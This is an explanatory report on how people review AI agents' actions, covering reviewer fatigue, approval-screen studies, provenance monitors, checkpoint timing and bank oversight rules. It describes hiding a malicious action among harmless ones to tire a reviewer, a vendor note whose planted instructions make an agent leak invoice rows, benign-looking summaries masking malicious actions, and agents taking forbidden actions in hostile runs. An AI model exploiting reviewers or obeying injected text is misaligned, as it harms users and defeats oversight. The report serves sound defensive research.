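An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. Asking for review less often makes this attack harder but doesn't prevent it. In Turan's simulation, a strict setting escalated 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, who missed the attack 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Under a looser setting that escalated 26%, the reviewer caught the attack every time until there were about 100 harmless actions, but missed it 80% of the time with 250.

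### Learning when to defer to a person

Fatigue-aware review and limits on reviewers' workloads both come from research on learning to defer, and Turan doesn't claim to have invented either. In learning to defer, software learns whether an AI model or a person should decide each case. A simple system defers to the person when the model is unsure. A better one also estimates whether the person is likely to be right, since a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the person.

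Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added limits on how many cases each person can handle. Without such limits, the software might send every case to the best analyst. Their system, DeCCaF, works in three steps:

1. One model estimates the chance that the AI's own answer is right.
2. Another estimates the chance that each analyst would be right, using past records in which only one analyst decided each case.
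3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, looking for the most reliable set of decisions that keeps within everyone's limit.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, it reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. It was significantly better than an earlier deferral method in five scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. DeCCaF limits the number of cases but does not model fatigue, so it treats an analyst as equally reliable on the last case of the day and on a similar case in the morning.

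*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models human fatigue. In its system, FALCON, a simulated person's accuracy rises over the first few cases, then falls along an S-shaped curve. The software decides whether to send each image to the person based on the image and how many cases the person has already handled. Each image sent raises that count and changes the person's accuracy on later images. Zhang and colleagues trained the software to maximise correct answers over a whole session of 100 or 200 images, while keeping the person's share of the work within a set range. The software could therefore learn to save the person for images where their help mattered most.

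Averaged over different divisions of the work, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative on four image collections. When Zhang and colleagues trained each method for a particular fatigue pattern on one of the collections, FALCON led by 0.8 points if the person stayed accurate and by 5.0 points if they tired rapidly.

The people in these tests were simulated, but Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of radiologists. The radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings, a much gentler decline than Turan assumes. If a refund reviewer tired at the same rate, even the 100th review would cost $2 and prevent $3.30 of loss. The same rule could then justify at least 100 reviews instead of 55, so the choice of curve matters more than the precision of the calculation.

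### Disagreement over which actions are risky

The cost rule also assumes that people can agree on which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

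κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority view matched Turan's label for 74% of the actions, so a different person's labels could have changed the simulation's results considerably.

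The figure is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree, because Turan instructed the model to adopt different attitudes to risk. People can agree closely about what an action does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labeled 120 agent tools. Their kappa was 0.89 both for whether a tool handles sensitive data and for whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment. Whether a particular user should allow an action is a separate question that depends partly on how much risk that user will accept.

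Two managers applying the cost rule might agree on the chance that a software update fails but disagree about how bad the failure would be. A better risk model can't settle that disagreement, so the company has to choose this value, H, ideally before it sets the threshold. Turan says this difficulty doesn't apply to problems such as bank fraud, because the truth usually comes out later and the bank can measure whether its staff or its software was right more often.

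### Experiments with real reviewers

Yan also tested how well people review an agent's actions. The participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight actions automatically and left the other ten for participants to review, including all seven that went beyond the task.

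The people who saw every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those who saw ten blocked 53.9%. Asking less often didn't improve the reviews, although the difference could easily be chance in groups this small. There were 113 participants in total, including a third group who set their own rules. Even 18 requests is below the capacity of 25 in Turan's example, so the experiment is a weak test of fatigue. But Turan's reviewer would have caught everything in that range, while Yan's participants missed at least 40%. If reviewers caught only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, a $2 refund review would never pay for itself.

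People also disagreed about the same action. Of the 34 who reviewed everything, 12 let the assistant read private messages and 22 refused.

Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. With ten decisions, they spent 120 seconds, or 12 each. The refund example assumes a much more careful review, since $2 pays for two minutes of work at $60 an hour. An 8-second glance would cost about 13 cents, ignoring any delay, and would be worthwhile even if it caught only 3% of wrong refunds. Quick approvals can make economic sense, but a company that relies on them shouldn't assume they catch most mistakes.

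Reviewers may also change over months, which a model that starts each session afresh would miss. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of human programmers' pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

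This is consistent with reviewers paying less attention, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. If the agents' code improved, p fell, and less checking would be correct under the cost rule. The typical delay before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in the queue. The data can't show how long anyone spent reading.

People seem to roughly weigh the stakes against the time that checking takes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they checked an AI system's work less closely when the stakes seemed low or they were short of time. But they may misjudge when checking is unnecessary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A company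 therefore has to estimate d by measuring how many known mistakes reviewers catch, rather than by asking them how sure they are.

An error in the estimated success rate of human review can greatly change how much review a system appears to need. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases a company must send to people to reach a chosen level of reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate from 90% to 80% increased the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. The calculation treats this rate as fixed, but the extra cases could tire reviewers and lower it further. The company might then never reach its target by sending more work to the same people.

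Adding reviewers avoids this problem. In the refund example, two people who each tire after 25 reviews could check 110 refunds between them before further reviews were no longer worthwhile. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's pull requests, and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals.

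## Asking people to approve a workflow instead of one action

A company asks its agent to prepare a customer report for an outside marketing agency and says that only regional totals may leave the company. The agent reads the customer list, copies every customer's name and address into a file called summary.csv, and asks to email the file to the agency. It has permission to read the list, write files and email the agency, but together these steps would break the company's rule.

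The person who receives the last request sees an ordinary tool, an approved recipient and a harmless file name. To judge the request, they would need to know what went into the file and remember a restriction from the start of the task, but the prompt includes neither. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending the file to a forbidden address, is visible in the request itself.

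### Four screens for the same decision

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen helps people catch such violations. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor the totals only. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into the file it then asks to send. The study compared four screens:

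- The conventional prompt gives a short description of the action.
- The second screen adds the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log adds the user's original instructions and every earlier event in time order.
- The ledger contains the same facts as the log but arranges them around the decision. The user's restriction is at the top, the relevant events stand out, and a sentence above the buttons gives the combined effect: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer them to the auditor.

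The ledger doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each screen. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half the requests were unsafe. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right. Lower scores are better.

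| Screen | Unsafe requests refused (of 120) | Legitimate requests refused (of 120) | Comprehension | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 54 (45.0%) | 10 (8.3%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact inputs | 68 (56.7%) | 12 (10.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Log | 81 (67.5%) | 15 (12.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Ledger | 91 (75.8%) | 17 (14.2%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

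Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Replacing the conventional prompt with the log added 27 correct refusals, and rearranging the log into the ledger added 10. The second gain may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The time saved is a little more certain, at 5.4 seconds with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0. The study therefore supports showing reviewers the history more strongly than it supports arranging that history as a ledger.

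Both fuller screens also made the work harder. The ledger took twice as long as the conventional prompt, and people's workload ratings rose from 27.3 to 43.0. Since a person can do only a limited number of careful reviews, a screen like this suits a few important decisions better than every file edit.

Wrong refusals would matter more in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people refused at the same rates, ledger users would refuse about 18 legitimate requests for each unsafe one they stopped. The ratio for the conventional prompt is almost the same, so the ledger prevents more harm but interrupts more legitimate work.

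The ledger did not help when the violation depended on a chain of steps, such as rows passing through two intermediate files before reaching the attachment. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect one sentence is too short to explain the chain, and suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

### How the software knows what is in the file

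In the experiment, the statements about consequences were always correct. A working system has to produce them itself, without relying on the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks where each file's contents came from. If the agent reads sources z₁ to zₖ and then writes a file z′, the new file inherits all their origins:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

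Here L is the set of a file's recorded origins. In the customer report, summary.csv inherits the customer list as an origin, and so does any later copy under another name. Origins alone can't distinguish a copy of the customer list from a proper table of totals, because both come from that list. The monitor must also use its record of whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete. In a test on 120 scripted violations, it flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. On 120 similar but harmless cases, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

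The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Two small open-weight models carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 hostile runs without the monitor and in 13 with it. The number of harmless tasks they completed fell from 214 to 206 of 240. When part of the record was missing, detection of cumulative violations fell from 69 to 51 of 80, and the agent finished only 76.7% of harmless tasks because the monitor blocked every "unknown".

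The monitor caught 89% of violations in its test, while ledger users refused 76% in theirs. The cases differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to have a person repeat checks that software can settle. Hossain and colleagues propose sending people the "unknown" cases, with a clear statement of what evidence is missing.

### What an approval screen should show

Like an agent's stated reasoning, a short summary can mislead the reviewer. If the monitor misses the copied addresses, the summary may describe the email as harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks in which a malicious action reaches the reviewer with a benign-looking summary.

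Hossain and colleagues therefore argue that an aid should make a conclusion cheaper to check, and not merely assert it. A warning such as "this may leak customer data" leaves the reviewer to trust it or investigate from scratch. Their design principles would give the customer report a screen with four parts:

1. The restriction in the user's own words: "Send regional totals only."
2. The exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the record. If any of them changes after approval, the software checks again.
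3. The combined effect in one sentence: summary.csv contains customers' names and addresses, and this email would give them to the agency.
4. Links to the step that copied the rows and to the file itself, with any gap in the record marked as a gap.

The experiment didn't include false summaries, so it can't show whether reviewers would use the links to catch one. A smaller study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for concern. In it, 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. One display listed the agent's steps. A new one added a checklist of the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions, and links to the evidence for each.

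People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The checklist may have contributed, since it showed a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement. With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, but they show why links to evidence may not be enough if the claims come from the agent.

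Participants did value the list of assumptions, because it showed choices that the agent had made without asking. In the customer report, for example, the agent might have counted only customers who bought something this year. This could change the totals a lot, and the send request would not show it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring software can find such choices and point to the evidence. But the list has to be short. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

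### How often to interrupt a long task

The timing of an approval screen matters as well as its design. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when an agent should ask a person to confirm its progress. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When the result looked wrong, people usually searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

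The model chooses the checks that minimise the total time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check is after step j. The expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × (D + F + R + T*(m − 1))

C is the time to confirm the result at step j. If there is an error, D is the time to find it, F is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time for the agent to repeat steps m to j. T* is the shortest expected time to finish the task from a confirmed step. The software works backwards from the end to find the best next check after every step.

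An eight-step shopping task with 20-second steps shows the trade-off. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent repeats only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is at step 7, the earlier check saves no repeated work, but it leaves fewer steps to search for the mistake.

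Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Checks during the task cut the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

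The saving in ordinary use is probably less than 13.5%, because every task in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and an extra check would only add time to those. The researchers also assumed in their model that people recognise an error when they check. In the first study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, and Hossain and colleagues' reviewers missed many more.

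The model counts only time, which is a more serious limit for the customer report. For a 16-step image task, the recommended schedule is a check after nearly every step if each step is right 70% of the time or less, but a single check at the end if each is right 99% of the time. On that schedule, a person would check a reliable agent's work on the customer report only after the email had gone out. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

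### What people miss while watching

Continuous supervision narrows what people notice, even though it might seem to avoid the choice of when to check. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

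People supervising the agent avoided some of the tricks more often than people working alone. They avoided the pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time, compared with 33%. Tang and colleagues report improvements in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published table shows improvements in 10, with four unchanged and two worse. Each rate comes from about 11 people. Participants often avoided a trick by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected.

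Meanwhile, people noticed less of the page when supervising the agent. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and 13 had to guess why it made its choices. But participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, which suggests that a few well-placed requests would work better than constant watching.

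### Four checkpoints on one task

Suppose the customer report takes ten steps. The agent reads and cleans the list in steps 1 to 3, builds the summary in steps 4 to 6, writes the email in steps 7 to 9, and sends it in step 10. It copies the names and addresses at step 5. The table compares four places where a person could check the work.

| Position | Errors the person can catch | Work lost if the answer is no | What the person must read |
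|---|---|---|---|
| At the plan | A misunderstood request, a missing step or the wrong recipient, but not the copying at step 5 if the plan says "summarise by region" | Only the planning | The request and the plan |
| At an intermediate result, after step 6 | Wrong or forbidden data in the summary, but not later mistakes in the email | Steps 5 and 6 | The summary and how the agent made it |
| Before the irreversible step, after step 9 | Any error so far, including a forbidden combination of steps, if the screen shows the history | Steps 5 to 9, but no data has left the company | The restriction, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect |
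| At the end, after step 10 | Any error that left a trace, including what the agent actually sent | Steps 5 to 10, and nobody can recall the data | The result and the record of the whole run |

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared checking an agent's plan with checking its execution. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking trips. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, correct its steps during execution, do both, or do neither. In one task, the plan combined two actions in a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and 10–13% did after editing it. In another task, the plan was good but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary. Editing the plan didn't help, while step-by-step control raised the share of correct results from 3–6%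 to 22–23%.

Most errors survived in both tasks, so neither check was reliable. People also trusted plausible plans too readily. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted each of the three flawed ones. Some of that trust was harmless, since one flawed plan still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. Editing could also spoil a good plan. In one task, 89% to 95% of results were correct when people couldn't change the plan, compared with 75% to 82% when they could. So when Claude Code users reject plans, as they often do, the work may not always improve.

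An intermediate check is worthwhile mainly when later work depends on the result. In this workflow, checking the summary after step 6 keeps the agent from writing an email based on the wrong file. The check before step 10 is harder to drop because it is the reviewer's last chance to keep the addresses inside the company. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and staged execution. The agent could, for example, save the email as a draft for the reviewer to open.

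A review at the end can still correct the agent's answer or improve the next run, but small errors are easy to overlook in a long record. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

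A workflow diagram can reveal some errors that are hard to see in the finished result. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes an agent that read a list of existing reviews, then updated a spreadsheet without using the list to filter out those reviews. The mistake was visible in the diagram because there was no link between the two steps.

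## Human approval in banks and under the EU AI Act

Banks had people approve large payments long before they used AI agents. A bank that lets an agent prepare payments has to decide which ones a person still reviews, and regulators increasingly want it to justify that choice.

Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank's payments agent to send €480,000 to a supplier it has never paid. If the account number came from a fraudster, the bank may never recover the money.

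### One transfer, step by step

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for checking such actions, written with banks and technology companies. It covers agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments or submitting trading orders, according to Fintech News Singapore. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes a "governance checkpoint" between every decision an agent makes and its execution. This checkpoint is closer to a runtime monitor that escalates some actions to a person, and is not itself a human approval step.

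The manufacturer's transfer might go through SAFR as follows, with the bank's limit and the phone call invented for illustration:

1. The agent declares the payment it proposes, including the payee, the account and the amount.
2. Software checks what the bank has authorised the agent to do. The agent may prepare any transfer but can release only those up to €10,000.
3. Software assesses the risk. Treblle, a company that sells API software, lists five factors: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how severely it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A large payment to a new payee scores badly on several of these, so it goes to a person.
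4. A bank employee phones the supplier on a number that didn't come from the payment request, then approves, changes or refuses the payment.
5. If she approves it, the payment system sends the money. A tamper-evident log records the proposal, the rules that the software applied and the outcome.

Most actions would never reach step 4. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the framework assumes agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice.

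SAFR is only a proposal. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what MAS might require later.

### What Singapore expects of its banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) set out its expectations in its Guidelines on AI Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The proposed guidelines listed human oversight among the controls that an institution should apply in proportion to the risk of each use (MAS, 2025).

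The risk assessment considers how much harm poor performance could cause and how autonomous the system is, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Proofreading emails requires only a basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information. Credit decisions need much stricter controls. An agent that could release €480,000 by itself would presumably rank high on both factors, and requiring a person's approval would lower its autonomy. The bank remains accountable even if it bought the agent from another company.

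The draft guidelines also addressed the quality of the review. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that human oversight should account for decision fatigue and for automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, and that institutions should document when people intervene. Those records would give a bank some of the evidence it needs to find out whether its reviewers are paying attention.

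The expectations take effect in two stages, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Those on board oversight and risk assessment apply from 7 October 2027, and the rest, including those on human oversight, apply from 7 October 2028. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. For now, the guidelines seem to let each bank decide which payments a person must approve.

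### What the oversight costs

In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service AI agent. Tokens, the units of text companies pay for when they use a language model, made up another 20% to 25%.

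If those shares are right, a bank would save much more by reducing human review than by finding a cheaper model. Halving the 72% spent on oversight would cut variable costs by 36%, while halving the 23% spent on tokens would cut them by 11.5%.

The estimate is weak evidence about banks in general, because it describes a single agent and Pan's article doesn't explain how McKinsey calculated it. What counts as oversight is also unclear. For a customer-service agent, it could include taking over difficult conversations, which is a different job from approving the agent's actions. The estimate gives only oversight's share of the cost, not the amount, and that share could be large simply because the model is very cheap.

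Under the rule that a review should cost less than the loss it prevents, checking large payments is much easier to justify than checking small ones. Suppose the check, including the phone call, takes half an hour and costs €30. For transfers of €480,000, it pays for itself if it prevents one complete loss in every 16,000 transfers, but for payments of €50, it would have to prevent a complete loss on more than 60% of the payments.

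Human approval also depends on having enough reviewers. McKinsey expects one employee to supervise 20 to 30 agents, according to Banking Dive. In an eight-hour day, that employee could do 16 half-hour checks, fewer than one per agent. This could work if large transfers are rare and software handles nearly everything else, but it leaves no time for careful approval of routine actions.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

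Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. This requirement probably wouldn't apply to the manufacturer's transfer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include making payments. The list does include assessing a person's creditworthiness, though it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 14 would therefore apply if the same bank used an agent to assess personal loan applications.

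The company that provides the system must design it so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

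Under Article 26, the bank must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the agent recommends refusing a loan, the loan officer must be able to understand the recommendation and grant the loan anyway. Software that only let her click "accept" would fail Article 14. If the software allowed overrides but her manager penalised every one, she would hardly have the authority that Article 26 requires.

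Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, although the EU's data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 14 addresses over-reliance only by requiring that the officer be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, but someone can know about automation bias and still approve a bad recommendation.

The Act requires a second person to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd. Nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule doesn't cover a customer who unlocks a banking app with her face, because the app only confirms that she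 is who she claims to be.

A bank can still require two people to approve each large transfer. If each misses 40% of the bad ones and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 16%. The benefit is much smaller if each assumes the other has phoned the supplier, so it makes sense that the biometric rule requires separate checks.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

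### Evidence that approval works

A bank could give its reviewers every power in Article 14 and still not know whether they catch mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether they do. The September working draft comes from a group led by Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The group argues that US banks lack clear supervisory expectations in this area because federal agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk in April 2026.

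An Agent Reliability Profile is a document in which a bank makes a testable claim about one agent as it is actually set up. The scope of the claim for a deployment D is:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the agent's level of autonomy, O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The claim is that the agent works reliably within these limits. Suppose the bank uses a separate agent for large transfers, and a person must approve each payment. O would be large payments for business customers, A⁺ would include drafting a transfer and sending it once approved, A⁻ would include changing the agent's own permissions, and C would include the approval step and the log.

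Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits and nobody approves its actions at the time. The bank would claim T2, where a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard.

The bank's settings alone don't justify classifying the agent as T2. If the approval log shows that people accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, because that is how it operates in practice. They list several kinds of evidence that could distinguish T2 from T3. The table gives assessments of the large transfers based on these kinds of evidence.

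| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to approve | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the request, let alone phoned the supplier | Whether a slow reviewer was reading or had left the desk |
| Share of proposals edited | That reviewers notice details and can change them | Whether the edits mattered, or whether few edits mean a careless reviewer or an accurate agent |
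| Share of proposals rejected | That reviewers are able and willing to refuse | How many bad payments they missed |
| What the screen displayed | Whether the reviewer could see the account and the consequences | Whether the reviewer looked |
| A second check on a sample of approvals | Mistakes that the reviewer missed | Mistakes that both people miss, or rare ones outside the sample |
| Planted errors | How often reviewers catch mistakes of a known kind | How often they would catch an unfamiliar fraud |

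The rejection rate is as easy to misread as Claude Code's approval rate, because it doesn't show how many bad transfers the reviewer missed. If a reviewer never refuses a good transfer and rejects one in 1,000, there may have been only one bad transfer per 1,000, or there may have been ten, nine of which the bank sent.

Planted errors can separate the two because the bank knows which proposals are wrong. Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing. The software occasionally shows the reviewer a proposal with a material mistake, such as a changed account number, and blocks that payment even if the reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors and reject one real transfer in 1,000, then about 1.1 in 1,000 real transfers are wrong, assuming real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

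That condition may not hold, because a bank can plant only the mistakes it thinks of, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Reviewers may also read more carefully because the tests make errors more common. A reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error, so the bank also has to count the good payments that reviewers refuse.

Reviewers check large transfers slowly, so a bank needs a long time to measure how reliably they catch errors. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. If the bank plants one error in every 20 proposals, a reviewer who does 16 half-hour checks a day would need about 62 working days to see 50 planted errors. But both example claims that Hsu and colleagues write out in full are valid for only a month, or until something important changes, such as the model. A bank could get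 results sooner by pooling several reviewers, but a good average could then hide one reviewer who approves everything.

The draft reports no trial of these measures. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which log patterns indicate careful review, or whether responses to planted errors predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. They also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish staff. Employees who feared losing their jobs over a missed test might refuse legitimate payments to be safe.

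Each of the four parts of a profile (autonomy, setting, actions and controls) gets its own level of assurance. Level 1 means that the bank has only described its agent, Level 2 that it has run its own tests, and Level 3 that an independent assessor has run them. The overall level is the lowest of the four:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

If an outside assessor had verified everything except the autonomy claim, and the bank had never tested its reviewers, the profile would still be Level 1. This rule makes sense for the large transfers, because strong access controls can't compensate for a reviewer who approves the wrong account. Outside assessors would also need the bank's own approval logs, since they can't learn from tests elsewhere how its staff behave at work.

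The tests might lead a bank to remove a person from some decisions. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 agent, with tested limits and a safe way to stop, may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an unreliable person. Their example of T4 is software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to review.

### When reviewers almost never intervene

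Pan argues that applying human approval too broadly can cancel out the savings from automation, and that banks need evidence of where reviewers catch serious problems and where they only add delay. If a bank's staff check 5,000 large transfers in a year and stop one, the bank can't tell from that count alone whether the checkpoint is wasteful.

But the number of interventions is a poor measure of waste. At €30 each, the 5,000 checks cost €150,000. They paid for themselves if the transfer they stopped would have lost the bank €480,000, but not if it would have lost €20,000. This comparison leaves out any fraud that never happened because the fraudster knew someone would phone the supplier.

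Pan accepts that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even when interventions are rare, as long as the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. If the manufacturer later disputes the transfer, the bank can identify an employee who had the authority to refuse it and show what she checked. With only a model's risk score, the customer would have no one to hold responsible.

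This is a good reason to keep some checkpoints, but only if the employee has a real chance to refuse. If she had ten seconds and a screen that hid the account number, recording her approval would shift the blame to her without protecting the customer. Accountability also doesn't always require a person to approve each payment. Hsu and colleagues' profile names an owner who answers for the agent and signs the claim about its limits. For small, reversible payments, holding that owner responsible is probably fairer than blaming a clerk who approves hundreds of them a day.
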